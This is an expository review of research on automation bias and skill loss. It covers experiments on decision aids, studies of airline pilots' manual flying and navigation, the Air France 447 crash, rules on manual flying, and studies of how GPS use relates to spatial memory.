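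People can show automation bias even when nothing else competes for their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found it in single tasks such as reading scans and electrocardiograms. Competition between tasks therefore can't explain every case, although it may still explain why people monitor a cockpit less closely when they are also flying by hand. Someone with only one task may want to save effort, or may trust the aid too much. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people who believed that computers make better decisions made more commission errors, but the relationship was fairly weak.

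### Professionals, partners and accountability

Professional pilots have also followed wrong automated advice, though they might be expected to do better than students who take part for course credit and have little at stake. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Mosier and others gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters did so, compared with a quarter when the checklist was a traditional one. Skitka's group later based their written scenario about the engines on this incident.

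In a 2001 experiment summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots whose aircraft had ice on the wings or the tail. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than without one. With an inaccurate aid they made fewer, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the aid was wrong. An inaccurate aid did more harm when it recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in their own first experiment. Between 36% and 50% of each group followed the wrong diagnosis, whether their aid only gave the diagnosis or also proposed or carried out the repair. But each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

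Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), tested whether accountability would make professional pilots more careful. The pilots, who were used to computerised cockpits, flew scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. They also reported that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been present, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's memory of what they checked.

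Holding participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment. The two results may differ because professional pilots already feel responsible for flying safely, so a researcher can add little, whereas participants in a laboratory game may feel no responsibility until someone asks them to justify what they did. Neither experiment tests that explanation.

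A second person is the traditional safeguard in a cockpit. Skitka reports a study in which 144 students flew a simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. One student in each pair flew, while the other helped to monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Having a partner made no significant difference to either type of error. The arithmetic may have kept some partners too busy to help, and some may have left the monitoring to the other person. A trained co-pilot with clearly divided duties might help more, although Skitka mentions that automation bias also occurred among professional crews in a parallel NASA study. No pilots flew alone in that study, so we cannot tell from it whether the second pilot reduced the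 bias.

The experimenters also tried two kinds of reminder, displaying the word "Verify" with every directive and telling participants in training that they must verify directives. Neither had a significant effect. Participants whose training explained omission and commission errors, and how people come to make them, made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. This training didn't reduce omission errors, which makes some sense, because a directive at least reminds a trained person to check something, and nothing does so when the monitor is silent.

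Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The crew study supports this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since its best-trained participants still followed more than two of six wrong directives. But training can reduce the bias, and letting people experience a failure may work better than telling them about one. In Manzey's second experiment, the experimenters told all the students that the aid could be wrong, and the students who had seen it make a mistake checked most thoroughly.

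### Is relying on the aid a mistake?

People have limited attention, and it may be reasonable to use little of it to check an aid that is usually right. In Skitka's first experiment, a student who did exactly what the monitor directed, and nothing else, would have got 88 of the 100 events right. Students with the monitor averaged 88.67, and students without it averaged 83.68. Always obeying the monitor would have beaten the average student working without it, so calling reliance a bias may seem unfair.

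But students with the monitor also had gauges and a map that were always right. They could have glanced at the relevant instrument after each directive, before pressing a button, so the 3.92 commission errors are hard to defend. The omission errors are easier to excuse, because catching the six unannounced events meant watching all the instruments as though the monitor weren't there. A student who did that would lose much of the benefit of having it.

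Students with the monitor were no better at tracking the target than those without it, even though tracking was the most demanding task. They also rated the experiment as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. These results give no sign that students used any attention they saved for something more valuable, though Skitka measured only a few things and may have missed it.

The students' own estimates make blind reliance look even less reasonable. They thought that about 82% of the monitor's directives were right, almost the same as the share of ordinary events that students without the monitor got right. If their estimates had been correct, obeying the monitor without checking would have gained them nothing over reading the gauges themselves. They benefited only because the monitor was more accurate than they believed. This argument isn't conclusive, because they made their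 estimates after the session and didn't know how well they would have done without the monitor.

Whether the aid was worth having also depends on how serious the errors are. Compared with the unaided group, students with the monitor got about 11.2 more of the ordinary events right and about 6.2 fewer of the events on which it failed. If all errors are equally serious, the monitor produces a net gain of about five correct responses. It does net harm if an error when the monitor fails is more than 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error (11.2 ÷ 6.2). That could easily be true in a real cockpit, where the failures may include unusual emergencies that the designers didn't foresee.

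The calculation also depends on how often the aid fails. Skitka's monitor failed on 12 of 100 events, which is a lot for safety equipment. If it had failed on just one, and people had made errors at the same rates, an error on that event would have to be about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary error before the monitor did net harm. But people might well check a more reliable monitor less, which would lower this figure.

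Some reduced checking is sensible. Over three sessions with their aid, students in Manzey's first experiment opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary for verifying a diagnosis, but kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. This saved effort without making the check less conclusive, though a researcher who counted only how often they checked would have called them complacent. They went wrong when they opened the necessary readings without paying attention to them, which took almost as much effort as a proper check and gave none of its protection.

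### What one session can show about skill

Skitka's comparison measures assisted performance. Students used the monitor for just over an hour and did not work without it afterwards, so their errors show that it changed their judgement while it was on, but not that they lost any ability to read the gauges themselves. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the study measured something close to the aid's immediate effect, with perhaps a little habituation by the final trials.

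In Manzey's first experiment, two hours of accepting or checking a computer's diagnoses did no visible harm to students' ability to make their own. The students learned to diagnose and manage faults by hand on the first day. On the second day, they worked by hand for 40 minutes, with an aid for two hours, and then by hand again. Their diagnoses were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and they made them faster, much like the students who had never had an aid.

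The results for controlling the system were different. While waiting for a repair, students had to keep the oxygen level within its target range. In one group, the aid had also done this once the students approved its plan. When these students returned to manual control, they kept the oxygen slightly less stable than they had at the start, while students who had controlled it themselves while using an aid had improved. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) only when the researchers combined the other two aided groups. Because everyone was still learning the task, the difference looks more like missed practice than deskilling. Manzey and colleagues warned that their experiment may understate the problem in real workplaces, where such effects would have months or years to develop.

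## Whether airline pilots can still fly without automation

The students in those simulators had an aid for a few hours at most. Airline pilots work with automation for most of their careers, so studying them is a better test of whether daily use gradually reduces skill.

Flying an airliner by hand means keeping track of where the aircraft is, deciding where it should go next, working out which control movements will take it there, and making them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe how separate systems take over these jobs. Before departure, pilots enter the whole route into the flight management computer, which then tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it reaches each waypoint and sets up the next leg. The flight director works out the control inputs needed to follow the route and displays them as a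 pair of crossbars. A pilot can follow the crossbars by hand or let the autopilot move the controls. The autothrottle adjusts engine power. Another system monitors the instruments, alerts the crew to failures and recommends what to do about many of them.

The flight director and the alerting system are decision aids, because pilots can disregard them. The autopilot and autothrottle do the work themselves, like the industrial machines Bainbridge had in mind. With the autopilot and flight director off, pilots fly on "raw data", which means they read their altitude, speed and heading from the basic instruments and decide for themselves how to move the controls.

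### What pilots forget when they stop flying

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups to fly a simulator on instruments, giving one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without flying. People could still control the aircraft well, although some of their control had become measurably less precise, never by enough to matter in practice. They had forgotten much more about procedures, such as which step came next.

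Casner explained the difference between hand-eye and cognitive skills in an interview for Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014). Hand-eye skills, such as riding a bicycle, come from repetition and tend to last once people have learned them well. Cognitive skills require people to stop and think. In flying, they include remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is wrong.

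Casner and colleagues say that American rules on recent experience reflect this difference. A pilot carrying no passengers may still fly by looking outside after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

Unlike Mengelkoch's participants, airline pilots fly regularly. Many airlines let them switch off the automation occasionally for practice. They are also supposed to follow what the automation does, for example by making their own rough calculation of where the descent should begin. If they do this conscientiously, they might keep their cognitive skills even though a computer does the navigating.

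### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 volunteers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew with a second pilot who worked for the experimenters and did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

To test hand-eye skills, the experimenters had the pilots fly a programmed route with different amounts of help. An error meant being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, being more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or drifting so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. These are the totals for speed, altitude and course together:

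| Phase of flight | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | not flown | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | not flown | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

The differences during arrival and approach were not statistically significant. During the missed approach, a busy time when the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. These figures come from the paper's table, which Werfelman (2015) reprinted in *Use It or Lose It*. The paper's text reverses the comparison by mistake.

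Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were a little rusty but largely intact. That seems fair for the approach but rather generous for the missed approach. They also found no link between errors and recent practice, but they had little practice to examine. Eleven of the 16 pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two ever turned off the flight director as well.

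In the navigation test, pilots had to find their way without the flight management computer, using radio beacons. These show the direction to or from a ground station, and pilots must retune and reset the equipment along the way. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to work the equipment.

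The pilots made most of their errors later. Four read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, but did not descend to it. Together they missed five assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Four did not set the course for the final approach and passed at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Three others misjudged that point by three miles or more. Three pilots went below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 pilots made no errors.

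The pilots made 27 errors in 160 opportunities (17%), compared with 10% when flying by hand on raw data. The tasks and tolerances differed, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but the gap is smaller than the usual summary of the study suggests. The navigation errors were more serious, though. When pilots missed an altitude on raw data during arrival, they were off by an average of 732 feet rather than several thousand.

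### Failed instruments and wandering minds

Casner and colleagues also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots, then caused three instrument failures. First, the pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. Later, the pilot's heading indicator showed the wrong direction. In both cases, other instruments in the cockpit still worked. Finally, all the airspeed indicators failed together.

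The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but they did not always check the fault. Only 11 of the 16 compared the faulty altimeter with the others. All five who didn't later strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did. Ten pilots cross-checked the heading, and nine diagnosed the fault correctly.

When the airspeed indication failed, 15 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column as a warning. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Half the pilots set off the stick shaker no more than twice, and the rest set it off between four and 13 times. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others on any of the three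 failures. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures instead of teaching a general method.

It is hard to judge unassisted skill from these results because the pilots believed the alerting system was on. Someone who expects a computer to identify a fault may put off investigating it, as the students with the faulty monitor did. The pilots might have cross-checked sooner if they had known the alerts were off. The navigation test avoids this problem because the pilots knew they were navigating without the computer.

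About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something else. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when following the flight director by hand and 6.9% on raw data. Some pilots thought about other things during time that the computer was supposed to free for following the progress of the flight.

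Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who habitually let their minds wander while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves, but easily distracted pilots might make more errors even without years of automation. With only 16 pilots, the estimates are also imprecise, and the correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

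The larger problem is that nobody knows how well these pilots flew before they spent years with automation, and the study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without it. It measured their skill but not how that skill had changed, so it can't be used to estimate Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect. A pilot from an older aircraft might also have missed a third of the speed assignments in a missed approach. That pilot would probably have done better with radio beacons, having used them every day, but we can't work out from the study how much better.

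An earlier experiment by Veillette (1995) did compare the manual flying of airline pilots used to automated cockpits with that of pilots used to conventional ones. The pilots from automated cockpits strayed significantly farther from the ideal flight path, according to *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues. This is closer to evidence that automation affects skill, although airlines don't assign pilots to aircraft at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment also tested hand-eye skill, which Casner and colleagues thought had largely survived.

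### Recent practice and total experience

Pilots of the same aircraft differ greatly in how much they fly by hand, so researchers can also compare them to see whether relying on automation affects skill. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline, and he published the main results with colleagues in 2010. The pilots had flown zero to ten approaches by hand in the previous month, averaging three.

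Each pilot flew a difficult simulator test with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had to follow radio beams down towards the runway in cloud and a crosswind. They could not see the runway at the height where they had to decide whether to land, so they had to climb away on one engine. An examiner judged 22% of the pilots tolerable but weak. All 66 had just passed their annual licence check, so the sample excluded anyone who would have failed that check.

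Ebbatson measured how closely pilots kept to the intended path and speed, and how much they moved the controls. Skilled pilots anticipate what a heavy aircraft will do and make small corrections, while less skilled pilots make larger and more frequent ones. Bainbridge described the same trouble in novices, who made the process swing around its target.

Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier airspeed on the approach (a correlation of −0.436 with the variation in speed, after allowing for total flying hours) and generally moved the controls less. Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance. Hours in older, less automated aircraft predicted some aspects of pilots' control movements, but not how accurately the aircraft kept to its path or speed. Past experience of manual flying therefore seems to do little to preserve the skill of pilots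 who no longer fly by hand.

Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures. About four of these comparisons would be statistically significant by chance, and 12 were, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result. It is still only a correlation. Pilots can often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who are good at it may do so more often. Ebbatson acknowledged that the amount of practice might depend on a pilot's attitude as well as on routes, seniority and weather.

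This result seems to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found no link between practice and hand-eye errors. Differences in measurement probably explain much of the disagreement. Casner's study counted an error when a pilot missed a speed by more than 10 knots, while Ebbatson recorded small variations throughout a harder flight and had four times as many pilots. Pilots could lose some hand-eye precision without practice and still stay within Casner's limits, which is roughly what Mengelkoch's group had found.

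Long-haul pilots are a natural group to study because they fly many hours for each landing. Haslbeck and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline scheduled nearly all of them for the test instead of asking for volunteers, which reduces the risk that only confident pilots took part. In the test, the autopilot failed after a missed approach, and the pilots had to fly the next approach and landing on raw data. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) exceeded the limits of their licence test.

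Nine failures are too few to establish a difference in failure rates, but the captains' typical deviations from the ideal path were more than twice as large as the first officers', a highly significant difference. The captains had made 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on executive decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the captains' larger deviations.

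*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger experiment, tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a raw-data approach. The four groups were captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul flying. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and the type of flying predicted precision better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than time since flight school or total experience. These results make rank and age less likely explanations for the difference.

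The experiment is good evidence that infrequent practice makes manual flying less precise, but it doesn't show that automation caused the difference. Automation is only one of several reasons pilots get little practice. A long-haul pilot would land less often even in an aircraft with no automation.

Pilots' opinions of their own manual flying are unreliable. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% believed flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse, while 7% believed their skills had improved. Gillen (2010) reports in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, these pilots had overrated themselves. So pilots may accept that their skills have declined without realising how badly they now fly by hand.

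### Air France 447

People who worry about pilots' manual skills often point to the crash of Air France flight 447, which Haslbeck and colleagues cite as a prominent sign that those skills are lacking. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

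The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the displayed speeds became wrong, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, near the highest altitude at which it could fly. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. It then fell at about 10,000 feet per minute. The captain returned during the fall, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although one of the speed displays had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

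The crew did not fly the aircraft adequately by hand. This would be deskilling only if they had once been able to do so, and the BEA's findings suggest they had not, which seems closer to never-skilling. Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Because the autopilot normally flies the cruise, they also had no routine opportunity to learn high-altitude handling on the job.

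The aircraft also gave the crew misleading information. Its computers stopped the stall warning whenever the measured speed fell too low. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose back up and the warning stopped. The flight director's crossbars kept disappearing and reappearing, and the BEA thought they might have influenced the pilot's response to the stall warning. No message on the crew's display identified the airspeed problem. The report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, attributes the pilot's excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by the lack of training.

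Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise also failed to react to stall warnings as expected, and tended to think the warnings were false, so any explanation that applies only to the Air France crew is incomplete. But those crews also flew automated aircraft, so their behaviour doesn't rule out a general loss of skill. In the 747 simulator, 14 of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. These pilots were also used to automation, although they knew they were in a simulator and had less reason to be frightened.

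Accidents are also a biased sample, because successful recoveries attract much less attention. Ebbatson mentions another A330 whose flight computers suddenly pitched it nose-down in cruise. Its crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and investigators praised their flying. We can't tell from either flight how often crews of automated aircraft can cope, or whether an earlier generation would have coped more often.

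Accident counts reveal little about whether automation erodes pilots' flying skills. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, identified 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which crews of commercial jets lost control in flight. In 41 of them (56%), reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. These cases show that such abilities matter and that crews sometimes lack them when they most need them, but not that the crews once had them and lost them through automation.

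### Rules on manual flying

The BEA recommended more pilot training without requiring proof of deskilling. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) reports that three of the agency's ten recommendations in July 2011 concerned training in manual flying.

Since then, regulators have mostly issued advice about routine practice. According to Leonidov, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended in 2013 that airlines include manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and encourage it on ordinary flights where possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave similar advice that year. In 2017 it recommended that airlines permit and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely can.

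Since 2019, airline pilots have had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft gets into an abnormal attitude or speed. They also have to pass regular proficiency checks. But Leonidov found no specific requirement to practise manual flying more often than the annual check, and notes that the checks usually include only short stretches of it. A pilot can therefore pass each year with little manual flying practice in between. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* describes EASA's newest rules, which match training tasks to simulators suitable for teaching them. These rules deal more with the equipment pilots use for practice than with how often they practise.

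Pilots who are free to practise flying by hand may still avoid it. Airlines use recorded flight data to detect deviations, and Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid manual flying for fear of triggering an alert. It also describes data from one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Without a figure from before automation, this again shows pilots' level of skill but not whether it has changed.

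Pilots may get fewer chances to practise flying by hand. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for approving an automated takeoff system on an Embraer regional jet. The system would be the first on a commercial passenger jet, so until now pilots have done every takeoff themselves.

### Whether practice restores the skill

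The most direct evidence that pilots can regain lost skill comes from outside the airlines. The FAA sponsored tests of 70 private and commercial licence holders, whose instrument flying tended to be worse the longer they had held their licences. Private pilots made up the deficit with an average of two and a half hours of flight instruction, and commercial pilots with one and a half, plus some ground instruction. If airline pilots recover as quickly, they would need little training to restore their skills, provided that someone notices the decline before an emergency.

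The right kind of practice probably depends on the skill. In an experiment on spaceflight tasks in the early 1970s, checklists and briefings were generally enough to counter the loss of procedural skill, while flight control seemed to need some simulator practice. Casner and colleagues suspected that following the flight director by hand does little for a pilot's ability to scan the instruments, because the crossbars show information that has already been interpreted. For navigation and diagnosis, they recommended more frequent practice in flight, in recurrent training or perhaps on computer-based simulators. Results from the seven pilots in their own study whose training had included puzzling instruments suggest that practice on familiar faults may not help with new ones.

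Nobody has a reliable figure for how often airline pilots need to practise. Leonidov models the loss of skill with the equation

R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt),

where R(0) is the pilot's initial skill, R(t) is what remains after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. For cognitive skills, Leonidov assumes a 30% decline over four months, which gives λ ≈ 0.089 per month. A pilot would then fall to 80% of their initial skill, the minimum that Leonidov accepts, after about two and a half months. But Leonidov credits the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who reported no such figure and could not have measured it, since they didn't follow anyone over time. Ebbatson's correlation doesn't supply a rate either. A better estimate would require an airline to assign pilots at random to different amounts of hand-flying and test them several months later.

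Pilots might also keep their cognitive skills by following the computer's work more actively, which would require no extra simulator time. Casner and colleagues suggested this but doubted whether people can do it for long, because it is hard to keep thinking about a system that almost never fails.

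## Satellite navigation and the ability to find one's way

Casner and colleagues could not tell how well their pilots had navigated before computers did it for them. Navigation on the ground is easier to study because researchers can compare guided and unguided people in the same streets, or ask volunteers to start using a device and test them again months later. A navigation app also fits the definition of a decision aid well, because it recommends each turn and the user decides whether to take it. Researchers usually call satellite navigation GPS, after the American Global Positioning System.

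People can find their way by learning a route as a chain of responses, such as turning left at the church. They can also learn where places lie in relation to one another, which psychologists call survey knowledge or a cognitive map. If a road is closed, they need the map to work out a detour. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* that learning responses depends on the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits, while building a map depends on the hippocampus, which is also involved in remembering events.

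Researchers test route knowledge by having people retrace a route or recall which way they turned at a junction. They test survey knowledge by having people point towards places that are out of sight, sketch a map or find a shortcut. In many studies, they also ask people to rate their sense of direction on a questionnaire.

### What people learn on a guided journey

In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues published an experiment in which three groups of people walked six routes. One group followed a GPS device, another used paper maps, and the third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had led them along it once. At each destination, participants estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the shape of the route. The GPS users did both less accurately than the unaided group. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review of 23 studies by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024),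 reports that the GPS users also walked farther and stopped more often than either of the other groups, but were just as likely to reach the destination.

The comparison with the unaided group is a little unfair, because those people had walked each route twice before drawing it. The device may also explain part of the difference. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that Ishikawa's group thought participants might have been unfamiliar with the technology. The small screen couldn't always show both their position and their destination, and its constant updates may have encouraged them to look down instead of around.

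In an experiment published in 2019, Ishikawa again compared GPS with a paper map. With GPS, people again travelled farther, took longer and stopped more often, but they estimated directions as accurately as with the map. People who use GPS instead of a map therefore don't always know less about where they have been.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In one by Münzer and colleagues (2012), people who followed route directions made fewer navigation errors than people using a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout of the area. Miola and colleagues found six experiments that compared what people learned with and without GPS. GPS users learned less in two, about the same in two, and more on at least one measure in the other two. But participants in one of those last two still had the GPS during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths than people who had asked for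 directions, but not more landmarks.

All these experiments measured what people learned about a particular place. Someone who has followed a phone around a city for a year may be lost when the battery dies but still able to learn the city as quickly as ever. That person lacks knowledge of the city but hasn't been deskilled. To test for deskilling, researchers would need to put people somewhere new without guidance and see whether heavy GPS use has made them worse at learning it.

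### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. The researchers interviewed each driver in detail to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use, then had the drivers learn two virtual mazes without guidance.

In the first maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the background. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently without moving the objects, so a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. Drivers who had learned where the path lay in relation to the pyramids could still find the object, but those who had learned "go left at the pyramids" would go wrong. In the second maze, drivers collected objects from four of eight paths and then had to find the rest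 without revisiting the first four. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and described how they had solved it.

Thirteen of the drivers returned about three years later and repeated the tests. The table gives correlations between GPS use and some of the results. For the retested drivers, the correlations are with the change in each result, after allowing for their original result and earlier GPS use.

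| Result | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices with new pairs, first trial | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Correct choices with new pairs, second trial | −0.08 | −0.68 |
| Quality of map | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Trials needed to learn the first maze | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Drivers with more GPS experience drew poorer maps and used fewer landmarks, but they learned the mazes about as quickly as the others. This suggests that they approached the task differently, and perhaps less flexibly, but were not worse at every part of it.

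The correlations in the larger group are weak. Dahmani and Bohbot tested only for effects in the direction they expected. None of the correlations with lifetime GPS hours was as large as 0.28, roughly the size needed for statistical significance in a conventional two-sided test of 50 people. The correlations among the 13 retested drivers are larger but very imprecise. The interval around −0.68, for example, runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The results with the new pairs are inconsistent, because GPS use was related to the first trial in one group and the second trial in the other. The map drawings are more consistent, but they don't establish that heavy users got worse, because heavy users may have improved less than light users on their second attempt.

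Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use came before the decline. They reason that if people were using GPS to compensate for poor navigation, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower. But the ratings barely correlated with lifetime hours of GPS use (0.07), and among the retested drivers, those who had used GPS more did not report a greater decline in their sense of direction.

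This argument works only if people's ratings reflect the ability that the mazes measure, but the ratings did not. They were unrelated to any result in the second maze. In the first maze, drivers who rated themselves higher learned faster but made more mistakes with the new pairs. A driver could therefore be poor at building mental maps without realising it, and use GPS more because journeys go better with it. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small follow-up.

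### Whether poor navigators use GPS more

Other studies of habitual users have the same difficulty. When Miola and colleagues combined 18 studies, they found that GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of an environment (a correlation of −0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). The first correlation means that GPS use accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people in this knowledge. It also combines experiments on guided journeys with surveys of long-term habits, so it isn't an estimate of lost skill. They rated about 69% of the studies they reviewed as having a moderate or high risk of bias. They think the influence may go in both directions, with people who struggle to learn places using GPS more and then getting less practice.

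Reliance on GPS may have more to do with people's confidence in their navigation than with their ability. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) reports that healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. But these drivers may have developed their skills long before GPS was common, so the result may not apply to people who grew up with it.

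The Montreal study also relied on drivers' memories of how much they had used GPS. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, checked this kind of report against phone records for 217 people in Canada and Australia over two weeks. Participants' estimates of how long they had used Google Maps that day agreed fairly well with the records (a correlation of 0.79) and were about three minutes too high on average. Remembering years of use is much harder, so this is only limited support for the Montreal estimates. Recorded use of Google Maps was unrelated to self-rated sense of direction. But people who travelled farther used it more, so two weeks of records may reflect how much people travelled more than how much they depended on the app.

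In a study of pedestrians, Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026) found that habitual use of navigation systems was linked to poorer survey knowledge only among people who had a mobile map during the test. If habitual use had damaged the ability itself, habitual users without the map should have had poorer survey knowledge too. The result looks more like what Wang and Baiocchi call habituation, with regular users perhaps paying less attention when they have a map. But habitual use was also linked to poorer route knowledge among people who relied on a map-based strategy, which habituation doesn't obviously explain.

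The best way to find out whether GPS use or poor navigation came first is to have people start using GPS and see whether they get worse at finding their way. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came close to doing this in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. For three months, 17 people used smart glasses that displayed GPS directions, while 16 others walked without GPS. Before and after, both groups learned their way around a virtual city with a map and then navigated it without one. Compared with the control group, the GPS users showed no significant decline in how efficiently they found their way or how accurately they pointed to places without the map.

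The study could easily have missed a gradual loss of skill. It was small and did not assign people at random. Those who wore spectacles, for example, went into the control group. The smart glasses also had technical faults, and participants spent an average of only 15 hours walking or cycling with them on and receiving GPS positions, far less use than a few years of daily driving with GPS would involve.

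### Brain activity during guidance

Popular articles on the harm done by satellite navigation often cite a brain-scanning study by Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*. They had 24 people study the layout of Soho, in London, and tour its streets for two hours. The next day, the participants lay in a scanner and watched films of ten walks through the area. On five of the walks, they chose the best turn at each junction. On the other five, they pressed the buttons indicated in the film instead of navigating.

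Javadi and colleagues found that when participants who were navigating entered a new street, activity in the back of the right hippocampus followed changes in the number of streets they could take next. When they had to take a detour, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex increased with the number of options they had to consider. Neither relationship appeared when participants were following instructions.

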